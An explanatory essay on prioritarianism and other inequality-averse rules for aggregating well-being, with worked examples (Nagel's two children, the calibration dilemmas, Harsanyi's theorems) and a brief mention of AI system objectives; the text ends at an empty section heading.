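# Priority to the worse off: concave and inequality-averse aggregation of well-being for AI systems and altruistic programmes

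## What is being added up, and what a concave rule changes

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. It offers one way for governments, charities and automated systems to combine the effects of a decision on many people into a single judgement about which outcome is better. Utilitarianism, an older view, adds up everyone's well-being and counts equal gains equally. Prioritarians first transform each person's well-being with a concave function, a curve that keeps rising but flattens, and then add up the results, so a gain near the bottom raises the total more than an equal gain near the top. Philosophers took up the idea in earnest after Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. Economists had worked with the same mathematics since the 1970s, as Adler and Norheim (2022) recount in *Prioritarianism in Practice*.

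Parfit started from a dilemma that another philosopher, Thomas Nagel, had imagined. A parent has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. Parfit put numbers on it:

| | First child | Second child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
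| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The suburb has the higher sum, since the first child gains five units there and the second loses only one. Nagel still thought it more urgent to help the second child, though he allowed that other considerations might outweigh that urgency.

The numbers stand for well-being, meaning how well each child's life goes for that child, not for money or medical care. Parfit stipulated that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit wherever it falls, so rising from 99 to 100 is as large a gain as rising from 9 to 10. Without that stipulation, we could not ask whether a given benefit matters more when it goes to the worse-off child. Parfit also warned that such figures suggest a precision that does not exist.

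The units must also be comparable between people, which is one of the requirements Adler and Decancq (2021) set for a well-being measure in *Well-Being Measurement*. If someone multiplied only the second child's numbers by six, the city would have the higher sum, by 80 to 79, although neither life had changed. The result can also depend on whether the scores cover whole lives, as they do in most of the literature, or only the present. A person who is badly off today may have had a much better life overall than her neighbour, so giving priority to whoever is worse off now can mean helping the person with the better life.

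### The rules and their formulas

A social welfare function is a rule that turns a list of well-being levels into a score for ranking outcomes. For n people with levels w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the main candidates are these:

| Rule | How it ranks outcomes | City | Suburb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ | 30 | 34 |
| Prioritarian sum | g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), with g increasing and strictly concave | depends on g | depends on g |
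| Maximin | min(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) | 10 | 9 |
| Leximin | compare the lowest levels; if they tie, the second lowest; and so on | 10, then 20 | 9, then 25 |
| Generalised Gini | k₁ × lowest + k₂ × second lowest + … + kₙ × highest, with k₁ > k₂ > … > kₙ > 0 | 40 (weights 2 and 1) | 43 (weights 2 and 1) |
| Nash welfare | w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ | 200 | 225 |

Maximin, which economists associate with the political philosopher John Rawls, considers only how well the worst-off person does. It ranks (20, 10) and (25, 10) equally, although the second is better for one child and worse for neither. Leximin avoids this problem. Endriss (2019), in *Axiomatics of Fair Allocation*, describes it as keeping the allocations in which the poorest person does best, then keeping those among them in which the next-poorest does best, and so on. Both rules rank the city first. They would still do so if the suburb offered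 the first child 2,500 units instead of 25, because under both rules no gain to someone better off can make up for any loss to the worst off.

The generalised Gini rule is less absolute. With two people, it ranks the city first only if the lower position carries more than five times the weight of the higher one. Its weights depend on rank, so the worst-off person gets the same weight at level 9 as at level 900, as long as everyone else is better off. A prioritarian's weights depend only on each person's own level. The two kinds of weighting can be combined, as in Araar and Duclos's (2001) family of measures for incomes, which uses both a concave function and rank weights.

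Nash welfare multiplies people's well-being levels, and it belongs with the prioritarian sums. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking a logarithm never changes which of two positive numbers is larger, so ranking by the product is the same as ranking by log w₁ + log w₂ + … + log wₙ. A practical advantage of the product is that its ranking stays the same when one person's numbers are all multiplied by the same positive constant. Multiplying the second child's numbers by six reversed the ranking by sum, but the products become 1,200 for the city and 1,350 for the suburb, so the suburb still ranks higher.

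Prioritarianism is thus a family of rules, one for each choice of g. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) sets out a short list of axioms that define the family but do not settle the shape of the curve.

### How sharply the curve bends

Most applied work narrows the choice to a single number. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a measure of income inequality with an adjustable inequality-aversion parameter, whose later use for taxation Sattinger (2019) traces. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, apply the same form to well-being, with the parameter written γ (gamma):

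g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ) for γ other than 1, and g(w) = log w for γ = 1.

At γ = 0 this is the utilitarian sum. At γ = 0.5 it is twice the sum of square roots, which gives the same ranking as the sum itself. At γ = 1 it is Nash welfare (the sum of logarithms), and as γ grows without limit the ranking approaches leximin. The slope of the curve, w^(−γ), is the moral weight of a small gain to someone at level w. A small gain to a person at 10 therefore counts 2^γ times as much as the same gain to a person at 20, which is about 1.4 times at γ = 0.5, twice at γ = 1 and four times at γ = 2.

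Raw scores at different values of γ are in different units, so they are hard to compare. The equally distributed equivalent avoids this problem. It is the level w* that would be exactly as good, if everyone had it, as the actual unequal distribution, so n × g(w*) = g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ). Suppose one person is at 80 and another at 20, which gives a mean of 50. The square roots are about 8.94 and 4.47, their average is about 6.71, and squaring that gives 45. Someone who holds the square-root view would therefore accept a loss of up to five units of average well-being, or 10%, to make the two people equal. The equivalent is 40 under the logarithm, 32 at γ = 2, and 20 under maximin.

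The same calculation for Nagel's children runs as follows.

| γ | City | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian sum) | 15.00 | 17.00 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 14.57 | 16.00 |
| 1 (logarithm, Nash welfare) | 14.14 | 15.00 |
| 1.8 | 13.49 | 13.55 |
| 1.9 | 13.41 | 13.39 |
| without limit (maximin, leximin) | 10.00 | 9.00 |

A parent who weighs well-being by its square root or its logarithm moves to the suburb. The city ranks higher only when γ exceeds about 1.88. Choosing the city gives the second child one more unit and the first child five fewer, so the step from 9 to 10 has to outweigh the whole rise from 20 to 25. For that, a unit in the lower range must count more than five times as much as a unit in the upper range, and under the logarithm it counts only about 2.4 times as much.

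So Nagel's case, which philosophers use to introduce prioritarianism, separates people with a steep enough curve from everyone else, including prioritarians with less steep curves. Parfit saw that the view left the steepness open. He wrote that sufficient benefits to the better off could outweigh benefits to the worse off, and that to decide what is sufficient "we must simply use our judgement". A charity that says only that it gives priority to the worst off has not said enough for anyone to predict what it would do.

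Choosing γ does not settle the ranking unless the zero point is also fixed. If we subtract seven units from every number in the table of the two children, both sums fall by 14 and the suburb keeps its lead of four. But the city is now (13, 3) and the suburb (18, 2), so the products are 39 and 36, and the logarithm now ranks the city first. Adler and Treich stress that a utilitarian can ignore where the scale starts, while a prioritarian who uses the γ family has to fix the zero. They say this is a moral choice, because the weight of a small gain rises without limit as a person approaches zero. Setting the zero is, in effect, deciding which kind of life to treat as most urgent.

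The other main family, which Adler and Norheim (2022) call Kolm-Pollak in *Theory of Prioritarianism*, uses g(w) = −exp(−kw), with k above zero. Its ranking stays the same if a constant is added to everyone's level, but it can change with the unit of measurement unless k is adjusted to match. In the γ family, changing the unit never alters the ranking.

### Three curves that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion about priority to the worse off comes from mixing up three concave functions that can have the same formula but are used to answer different questions.

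One concave curve relates money to well-being. A thousand dollars does more for someone who earns $10,000 a year than for someone who earns $100,000, and nearly ten times as much if well-being rises with the logarithm of income. A utilitarian therefore already favours moving money from richer to poorer people, because the poorer person gains more well-being than the richer one loses, even when everyone's well-being has the same moral weight. A prioritarian accepts this and adds a second reason: the larger benefit also goes to someone whose benefits count for more.

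In most cases the two agree about the direction of a transfer and differ only about how far to take it. They can disagree about direction when the worse-off person is harder to help. Parfit pointed out that the diminishing value of money is an empirical generalisation with exceptions, and that when the better off would benefit more from a resource, utilitarians would give it to them. Nagel's second child is an exception of this kind.

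Another curve describes a person's attitude to risks to her own well-being. She might be offered either a life at level 50 for certain or a coin toss between 80 and 20, which has the same average. Many writers assume that the two options are equally good for her, an assumption that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Bernoulli. Others dispute it, because a chance of losing 30 units might reasonably count for more than an equal chance of gaining 30. If she weighs her own well-being by its square root, the toss is as good for her as a certain life at level 45. The same calculation gives 45 for two people at 80 and 20, which is why attitudes to risk are confused with priority to the worse off. In the coin toss, however, one person faces both possibilities and nobody has to be worse off than anybody else, so being cautious about one's own life does not by itself commit anyone to a view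 about how to treat two separate people.

Only the third curve, from well-being to moral value, is the prioritarian's g, and it is the hardest to observe. Suppose someone ranks income distributions by adding up the fourth roots of incomes. She might be a utilitarian who thinks well-being rises with the fourth root of income, or a prioritarian who thinks it rises with the square root and then takes the square root of well-being to get its moral value. Both views lead to the same choices about money, so we cannot tell from those choices which one she holds.

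Economists often derive the money curve from the risks that people accept. Adler and Treich build their well-being measure this way, from the functions that represent people's preferences over lotteries. This convention is workable, but it settles the second question by construction, because on such a scale a person is always risk-neutral about her own well-being.

The philosopher John Broome takes the worry further by asking why g(w), if it is the number that matters morally, should not itself be called the person's well-being. The prioritarian would then be adding up well-being as a utilitarian does, only in different units. The usual reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the two scales assign different sizes to benefits, and that one should settle how large a benefit is before asking how much it matters. That seems right, but it means that a value of γ is only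 as meaningful as the well-being scale it is applied to. A prioritarian who has no independent way to compare a gain at 9 with a gain at 20 cannot answer Broome.

### Why somebody has to choose

Anyone who allocates resources chooses how much priority to give the worse off, even if they do so unknowingly. A charity that ranks programmes by total well-being per dollar has chosen γ = 0, and one that always funds the most deprived group first has chosen something near leximin. Adler and Treich say that whoever backs a concrete climate policy makes a moral commitment, "implicit if not explicit", and the same is true of other allocation decisions.

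Designers of AI systems are in the same position when a system's decisions affect more people than its operator. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) offers the utilitarian sum and maximin as examples of objectives that would take everyone into account, and notes that this format suits developers, who already train systems to maximise a score. *Fairness and Efficiency Criteria* (Endriss, 2012) observed that computer scientists often took the sum for granted. Korinek and Balwit are wary of any complete formula, partly because it may leave out considerations such as duties and partly because people disagree. They suggest that systems follow only those rankings on which society broadly agrees. That works for easy cases but not for Nagel's, where a system that a parent asks for advice will recommend the city, recommend the suburb, or decline and leave the parent to apply her own rule.

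## Axiomatic arguments for and against extra weight for the worse off

A parent in Nagel's position can ask which general principles, or axioms, each rule for combining well-being satisfies. If she finds every axiom in a set convincing, and only one kind of rule satisfies them all, she has an argument for that kind of rule that does not start from her intuition about whether to choose the city or the suburb. The axioms below apply to comparisons between outcomes in which the same people exist, when the chooser knows what each option will lead to.

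Most of the rules share a set of assumptions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls welfarism. First, two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. Second, an outcome is better if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Third, who occupies which level makes no difference, so (20, 10) is as good as (10, 20). Maximin violates the second assumption, since it ranks (25, 10) no higher than (20, 10). Three further axioms distinguish the remaining rules.

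Under the **Pigou-Dalton** principle, moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement if the gap between them shrinks and nobody else's level changes. So (7, 5, 25, 5) is better than (10, 2, 25, 5), because three units have moved from the first person to the second. A utilitarian is indifferent between the two because both sum to 42.

**Separability** requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the well-being of people the choice doesn't affect. Suppose two people could have well-being levels of either 5 each or 10 and 3, while two others' levels stay the same. If 5 each is better when the others are both at 5, it must also be better when the others are at 80 and 30.

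**Continuity** requires that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change in everyone's level. Leximin violates this. It ranks (1, 9, 12, 15) above (1, 7, 50, 100) because the lowest levels are equal and the second-lowest is higher in the first outcome. If everyone in the first outcome loses even a billionth of a unit, its lowest level falls below 1 and leximin reverses the ranking.

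| Rule | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | no | yes | yes |
| Prioritarian sum | yes | yes | yes |
| Generalised Gini | yes | no | yes |
| Leximin | yes | yes | no |
| Sufficientism | no | yes | no |

Sufficientism gives people below a threshold absolute priority over people above it. Above the threshold, it adds up well-being without extra weights, so it violates the Pigou-Dalton principle there.

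Only the prioritarian sum satisfies all three axioms in the table. Adding other welfarist rankings would not change this, because any that satisfies all three must be prioritarian. Roughly, separability and continuity imply that the score is a sum with one term per person, impartiality implies that every term is the same function, and Pigou-Dalton implies that the function is concave. Anyone who rejects concave sums must therefore reject an axiom, and the arguments are about which one to reject.

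### Equality or priority

Egalitarians who care about both total well-being and equality have a simple reason to accept the Pigou-Dalton principle, since the transfers it covers reduce inequality without changing the total. Parfit accepted that such transfers are improvements but rejected this explanation.

Parfit's objection is about levelling down. If a misfortune reduces the better-off to everyone else's level, nobody gains but the inequality disappears, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must call the misfortune good in one respect. Egalitarians can add that the loss of well-being makes the outcome worse overall, and moderate egalitarians always do. But they must still accept that the outcome is better in one respect, and Parfit reported that many people find this absurd.

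He proposed instead the priority view, which does not depend on comparisons between people. He compared being badly off to being at a high altitude, where people find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

The disagreement is about reasons more than rankings. The encyclopedia reports a theorem that any welfarist ranking satisfying Pigou-Dalton and continuity can be written as total well-being minus a penalty for inequality. In the earlier example of two people at 80 and 20, the square-root view treats the outcome as equivalent to 45 each. That totals 90, so the penalty is 10. An egalitarian who calculated the penalty this way would fund the same programmes as a square-root prioritarian. The levelling-down objection therefore applies to one way of defending the concave sum and does not change what the sum recommends.

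The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin replies that the objection relies on an unstated premise that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He thinks this premise is false. A woman could conceive a child now whose life would be barely worth living, or wait two months and conceive a different child who would be happy. Having the first child seems worse, yet it is worse for nobody, since that child would not otherwise exist.

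Temkin's example refutes the premise as he states it, but prioritarians do not need that premise. Nils Holtug, who defends prioritarianism, asks whether (1, 1, 5, 5) is better in any respect than (3, 7, 10, 15), given how much worse off the people at the bottom are in the first outcome. One can find it hard to believe that it is better in any respect without holding a theory about what makes outcomes better. Holtug also offers a wider premise, which allows that coming into existence can be better for a person than never existing. This premise accommodates the case of the two children and still counts against levelling down, though philosophers dispute whether existence can benefit anyone in this way.

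Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, defends the Pigou-Dalton principle by appealing to people's claims. Each person has a claim in favour of whichever outcome is better for her, and when two people's claims conflict, the stronger one decides. In a Pigou-Dalton transfer, the better-off person would lose exactly as much well-being as the worse-off person would gain, so the size of the benefit gives neither a stronger claim. If their levels of well-being affect the strength of their claims at all, the worse-off person's claim is stronger. Nobody has a claim in favour of levelling down, so the argument avoids the levelling-down objection. But it depends on the premise that levels of well-being affect the strength of claims, which a utilitarian will deny.

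### People whom the choice leaves untouched

Generalised Gini rules satisfy Pigou-Dalton without being prioritarian, so the case for a concave sum also needs separability. The best-known argument for separability comes from Parfit's objection to maximising average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and Parfit thought that Egyptology could not be relevant to that decision.

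The same problem arises when the population is fixed. In the encyclopedia's example, a choice affects Able and Baker but not Rick, who lives somewhere remote. The Gini weights are 3 for the lowest level of well-being, 2 for the middle and 1 for the highest.

| | Able | Baker | Rick | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, Rick well off | 50 | 100 | 70 | 390 |
| Option B, Rick well off | 54 | 90 | 70 | 392 |
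| Option A, Rick badly off | 50 | 100 | 10 | 230 |
| Option B, Rick badly off | 54 | 90 | 10 | 228 |

Option B wins if Rick is at 70 and loses if he is at 10. At 70, Rick is between the other two, so Able has the largest weight and Baker the smallest, a ratio of three to one. At 10, Rick is at the bottom, the ratio falls to two to one, and Able's four units no longer outweigh Baker's ten. Whoever is choosing must therefore know how well off Rick is. This is plainly odd in Adler's framework, because it is hard to say why Rick's misery should weaken Able's claim against Baker.

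Temkin accepts that consequence. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit. He thinks the travellers should sacrifice more for inhabitants who are worse off than everyone else in the universe than for inhabitants who are better off, even when both have the same level of well-being and would receive the same benefit. Prioritarians answer that when the inhabitants are comparatively well off, the travellers may regret that they cannot send the asteroid to somebody needier, but this regret does not change the value of the benefit. This answer explains the intuition fairly well. Separability is also practical, since a decision-maker who accepts it can ignore everyone her choice does not affect.

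Few people have strong feelings about continuity itself, so its defenders point to the implications of leximin, which violates it. Suppose that Darsh and a thousand other people have the same serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets occasional headaches. One treatment would stop his headaches from becoming slightly worse, and the alternative would cure the other thousand people. Leximin requires treating the headaches, because Darsh is the worst off. This is a good reason to reject leximin, but it doesn't establish continuity. A rule could rank outcomes by one concave sum and break ties with a second concave sum. That rule is discontinuous and has none of leximin's extremism, but it departs from prioritarianism only when two outcomes tie exactly on the first sum.

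### The utilitarian axiom and the choice of scale

Utilitarians can propose their own axiom. When a choice would benefit one person, harm another and affect nobody else, the better outcome is the one favoured by the person with more at stake, and the outcomes are equally good if the stakes are equal. A welfarist ranking that satisfies this axiom must be utilitarian. The axiom contradicts Pigou-Dalton, because the stakes in a Pigou-Dalton transfer are equal. Each axiom is so close to the theory it supports that it is unlikely to persuade anyone who holds the opposing view. The economist John Harsanyi gave utilitarians an independent argument, based on choices under risk.

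Broome asks why g(w) should not itself count as a person's well-being. If it does, every prioritarian obeys the utilitarian axiom on the relabelled scale, and this dispute may be only about words.

The encyclopedia's reply is that nobody should rig the measure to match a moral view. For example, suppose that g is the square root, and that one person could rise from 9 to 16 while another could rise from 16 to 25. The second benefit is larger on the original scale, by nine units to seven, but both are one unit on the new scale. If what the two lives contain gives us reason to think that the second person would gain more, then the new scale is wrong as a measure of well-being, however well it fits the prioritarian's ranking. Pigou-Dalton also depends on an independent measure, since it compares a loss and a gain of the same size.

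### How small refusals add up

None of these arguments determines how steep the curve should be, which Parfit left to judgement. Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, show that there is much less room for judgement than one would expect. They adapt the economist Matthew Rabin's 2000 result about people who turn down small monetary gambles.

Suppose Ann's well-being is at level w − 0.9 and Bob's is at w, where a unit might be a year of very happy life. We can either raise Ann to Bob's level or raise Bob by one unit. Helping Bob produces a tenth of a unit more, but helping Ann makes the two equal, and Nebel and Stefánsson think it reasonable to help Ann. If a prioritarian would help Ann whatever w is, she must also prefer two people at w to one at w − 8 and the other at w + G, however large G is. She must likewise prefer a million people at w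 to half of them at w − 8 and half at w + G.

Their general theorem implies that a prioritarian who prefers (w, w) to (w − l, w + g) at every level w, with g somewhat larger than l, must also prefer (w, w) to (w − L, w + G) for much larger stakes L and G. Once L is large enough, this holds however large G is.

The compounding is easy to follow in Ann and Bob's case. Write d for the moral value of the 0.9 units just below w.

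- **Above w.** She refuses the trade at w, so the unit from w to w + 1 is worth less than d. She refuses it at w + 1 as well, so the next unit is worth less than the 0.9 units just below w + 1. Since the curve never gets steeper, those are worth at most nine-tenths of the unit from w to w + 1. Each further unit is therefore worth less than nine-tenths of the one before, and d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … never gets past 10d.
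- **Below w.** By the same reasoning in reverse, the first unit down is worth at least 10/9 of d, and each unit below it is worth more than 10/9 of the one above. Eight of them come to more than 13d.

So the loss of eight units outweighs any gain at all, even if w − 8 is a wonderful life.

A prioritarian may say that her concern fades for people doing well, and that she refuses the small trade only up to level 100. With everyone at 75, she must still refuse to lower half the population to 25 to raise the other half by 26,784 units. If she refuses a loss of 0.75 for a gain of 1, she must refuse to lower half the population to 55 even if the other half would rise to 1.67 million.

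In the γ family, refusing the trade at one level is enough, because the ranking stays the same when everyone's level changes in proportion. The formula gives these figures for two people who start at the same level:

| γ | Loss to one that a 1% gain to the other just balances | Smallest loss that no gain to the other can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.995% | none |
| 1 | 0.990% | only a total loss |
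| 2 | 0.980% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.952% | 15.9% |
| 11 | 0.901% | 6.7% |

Somebody who refuses to take 0.9% from one person to give another 1% therefore needs a γ of about 11, and must then also accept that no gain to the other person, however large, could compensate for a loss of 7%. With a γ of 1 or 2, the verdicts on large trade-offs look more sensible, but the priority in small ones almost disappears. For example, if two people are both at level 50 and γ is 2, taking 0.49 units from one to give the other 0.5 is an improvement.

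### Rank weights, and what the ways out cost

Generalised Gini rules avoid this problem. With two people, refusing to let the worse-off person lose 0.5 so that the better-off person gains 1 implies only that the lower position has more than twice the weight of the higher one. To justify a loss of 8, the gain would then have to be somewhat more than 16, which is not extreme.

The same problem arises in larger populations. Suppose 10,000 people are ranked by well-being, and for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, there is at least one situation in which someone would keep the two equal rather than let one lose 0.9 units and the other gain 1. She must then give each position less than nine-tenths of the weight of the position just below it, so over thousands of positions the weights shrink to almost nothing. She has to prefer everyone having well-being w to an outcome in which 5,000 people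 are two units lower and the other 5,000 are 1.23 × 10²²⁹ units higher. Even if she has this preference only for neighbours within the worst-off tenth, she must refuse a gain of 1.14 × 10⁴³ units each for 9,000 people to spare the other 1,000 a loss of two units each.

The standard Gini rule, with weights 1, 3, 5 and so on from the top, does not lead to these numbers. But it rules out the small trade only among the handful of people at the very top, because the tenth and eleventh best-off people have weights of 19 and 21, and 19/21 is already more than nine-tenths. It is odd for an egalitarian rule to be most sensitive to inequality there. Nebel and Stefánsson also test a rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from average well-being, and find a similar problem. They do not claim that every possible egalitarian rule fails.

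One response is to accept the large refusals, and Nojoumian (2024), in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, welcomes a version of them. He recommends curves with a ceiling, which in the γ family means γ above 1, so that some harms to a badly-off person outweigh any benefit to a fixed group of others. If one person is at 1 and another at 100, he thinks it wrong to impose a loss of 100 units on the first for any gain to the second. Many readers will agree about a harm that terrible, but a ceiling does not settle how small an uncompensable loss can be. At γ = 2 the threshold is half of a person's well-being, and in Ann and Bob's case it is eight units at any level of well-being. Nebel and Stefánsson ask why someone who accepts that should not go all the way to leximin. Nojoumian's rule also lets tiny benefits outweigh a terrible harm to one person if enough people receive them.

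The small refusals are easier to give up. Prioritarians favour Ann because she is worse off, but at a level of 50 she is hardly worse off, and a gap of 0.9 units does not obviously justify a premium of more than a tenth. A prioritarian who gives up these refusals, however, behaves almost like a utilitarian when choosing between people at similar levels. Nebel and Stefánsson say that if the small refusals are unreasonable, they would bet on utilitarianism itself.

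A sceptic might distrust all intuitions about quantities of well-being. That protects the concave sum from the dilemma, but it also removes the only basis Parfit offered for choosing a degree of priority.

Utilitarians who explain their dislike of income gaps by the diminishing value of money face a related difficulty. Suppose a utilitarian would refuse to take $500 from one person to give $1,000 to another whenever the two start with equal wealth of $100,000 or less. He must then prefer two people with $75,000 each to one with $67,000 and one with $17 trillion, even setting aside the political effects of such a fortune.

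### Aversion that changes with the level of well-being

Nebel and Stefánsson would prefer a new theory to any of these responses, but they are not hopeful of finding one. One recent candidate lets the degree of priority vary. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) start from hospitals, which tend to treat the sickest first in normal times and those most likely to survive first in a disaster. They want a rule that becomes more utilitarian as society does worse. But the rule determines how well society is doing, which in turn determines the rule. They resolve this circularity by requiring the two to be consistent.

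In their simplest version, social welfare v is a mixture of the average level and the lowest level, and the weight on the lowest is v itself:

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest, which gives v = average / (1 + average − lowest).

They apply the rule to ventilators. Weak patients have a 10% chance of survival and strong ones 50%, and a ventilator doubles either chance. If there are ventilators for half the patients, the rule gives weak patients priority as long as they make up less than 18.75% of all patients. If there are ventilators for only a fifth, the limit falls to 15%. Above the limit, strong patients get priority.

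The general form replaces this mixture with a set of possible weights on people, scores each outcome using the weights in the set that give it the lowest value, and lets the set grow as social welfare rises. The main axiom is that if an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it remains better when everyone's level shrinks in the same proportion. Echenique and colleagues also work out the reverse case, in which priority grows as society gets poorer. Someone might then prefer two incomes of $50,000 to incomes of $95,000 and $25,000, but reverse that preference when all these incomes double, choosing $190,000 and $50,000 over two incomes of $100,000. The γ family allows neither pattern, since its rankings never change when all levels change in the same proportion.

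To apply the calibration test to the ventilator formula, suppose two people are both at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whoever ends up lower has three times the weight of the other. A loss of 0.01 to one person therefore requires a gain of 0.03 to the other, and a loss of 0.1 requires a gain of 0.3, so refusing a small trade does not imply a more extreme refusal at larger stakes. At a level of 0.05, the ratio is only about 1.1 for either size of loss.

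That improves on the concave sum, but the improvement comes from a separate axiom, mixing invariance, rather than from the varying aversion. Under this axiom, if an unequal outcome is as good as an equal one, any blend of the two is equally good. This makes the trade-off a straight line on each side of equality, as it already is under a two-person Gini rule. The Gini rules are the members of the new family whose weights never change with the level of welfare, and the dilemma for 10,000 people applies to them in full. Letting the weights vary helps only by confining the extreme refusals to the welfare levels at which someone makes the small ones.

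The ventilator formula avoids the Gini rules' dilemma because it ignores gaps between people above the bottom. A transfer from the best-off person to someone in the middle changes neither the average nor the lowest level, so the formula violates Pigou-Dalton. It also violates separability, since a person at the bottom affects the ranking even when the choice does not affect her. The worst-off person's weight does not shrink as the population grows. If a million people are at 0.5, and a policy would lower one of them to 0.4 and raise all the others to 0.59, social welfare falls from 0.5 to about 0.496, so the policy ranks below the status quo.

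## Risk, the veil of ignorance and Harsanyi's theorems

Harsanyi argued for the utilitarian sum from the theory of choice under risk rather than from axioms about known outcomes. In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, Harsanyi (1953) imagined a person who chooses between societies without knowing who she will be. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) restated this argument and added a theorem that does not need the imaginary chooser. Both arguments lead to a sum, but it is a sum of well-being only if a further premise holds.

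### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi thought that an impartial person would choose as though she had an equal chance of being put in anybody's place. Applied to Nagel's two children, the reasoning has three steps:

1. The chooser has an even chance of being either child. For her, the city is a gamble between a life at 20 and a life at 10, and the suburb is a gamble between 25 and 9.
2. If she is rational, she follows expected utility theory. We can then give each life a number, its utility, such that she always picks the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average of utility.
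3. The utility of a life is its well-being. The city is then worth 15 to her and the suburb 17, so she picks the suburb.

When the number of people is fixed, ranking by the average is the same as ranking by the sum, so she chooses as a utilitarian would. Rawls later used the same kind of veil of ignorance but had his choosers follow maximin, so they pick the city.

Step 3 relies on the Bernoulli premise, that a gamble is exactly as good for a person as its average well-being. Expected utility theory implies only that she maximises the average of some utility function, which need not be linear in well-being. If her utility is the square root of her well-being, she ranks societies by the average square root of their members' well-being, which is a prioritarian sum divided by the number of people.

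Her attitude to risk now determines how much priority the worse off receive. She picks the city only if she is cautious enough about her own life, with a γ of at least about 1.88. If she liked risk and her utility were the square of her well-being, she would rather have an equal chance of being either of two people at 80 and 20 than be one of two people at 50, and the veil argument would support taking from the worse off to benefit the better off. Dropping Bernoulli therefore helps prioritarians only if caution is the right attitude to one's own well-being.

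The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that prioritarians can also reject the veil, because the chooser behind it might end up with either child's life, while each child gets only one.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other argument assumes that expected utility theory applies both to what is good for each person and to what is good overall. It connects the two with a principle called ex ante Pareto, which compares people's prospects, meaning the possible results for each person and their probabilities. One option is at least as good overall as another if it gives everyone at least as good a prospect, and it is better overall if it also gives somebody a better prospect.

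Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the theorem by dividing fruit between two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. Their derivation uses letters, but it is easier to follow with numbers:

1. For each person, a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. If an apple is as good for Ann as an 80% chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut, its utility for her is 0.8. Suppose that a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob.
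2. On the scale of overall value, two bananas are worth 1 and two coconuts 0. Suppose that one of each is worth 0.5, whoever gets the banana.
3. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's prospects vary, so ex ante Pareto makes the overall ranking follow hers. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is then as good as an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which makes it worth 0.4. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.25.
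4. Now compare two coin tosses. In a joint toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In a separate toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good.
5. The separate toss is worth the average of 0.4 and 0.25. The joint toss is worth half of whatever the apple and the strawberry are worth together, since tails is worth nothing. So together they must be worth 0.4 + 0.25, or 0.65.

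Overall value is therefore a sum with one term per person. An egalitarian should object to step 4. It treats good luck that two people share as no better than good luck that only one of them can have, so it gives no weight to the gap between them.

The numbers in the sum are utilities, which come from comparing gambles, and the derivation doesn't use amounts of well-being. Suppose a banana gives Bob 100 units of well-being, a strawberry 25 and a coconut none. His utility of 0.5 for the strawberry means that 25 units for certain are as good for him as an even chance of 100 or nothing, although that gamble averages 50. Bernoulli's hypothesis is therefore false of Bob, and his utilities for the three fruits are the square roots of his well-being, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

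The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* state the general result. With Bernoulli, ex ante Pareto, expected utility theory and impartiality between people, the theorem supports the utilitarian sum. If we replace Bernoulli with the assumption that a prospect's value to a person is the expected value of some concave function of her well-being, the ranking is prioritarian, with that same function as g. This may not be the function prioritarians want. If people are more averse to inequality than to risks in their own lives, as one survey suggests, a function derived from their risk aversion is less concave than the one they would choose for distribution.

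The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to Harsanyi's argument on the ground that utility and well-being can differ. Greaves defends him in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to any precise quantity. The early utilitarians could say that one life was better than another, but their terms did not settle how to compare the sizes of such differences. Harsanyi proposed a way to settle this and showed that, on that proposal, utilitarianism follows. Greaves thinks the remaining dispute is about the meaning of a word.

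That is a good defence of Harsanyi as an heir of Bentham. It is less effective against someone who thinks we can judge which of two benefits is larger from the contents of the two lives, since she can still ask whether people's preferences over gambles match those sizes. Prioritarians without such an independent measure are in a harder position. On a scale built from preferences over lotteries, such as Adler and Treich's, Bernoulli holds by construction, so they can escape the theorem only by rejecting one of its other premises.

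### A different curve for each person

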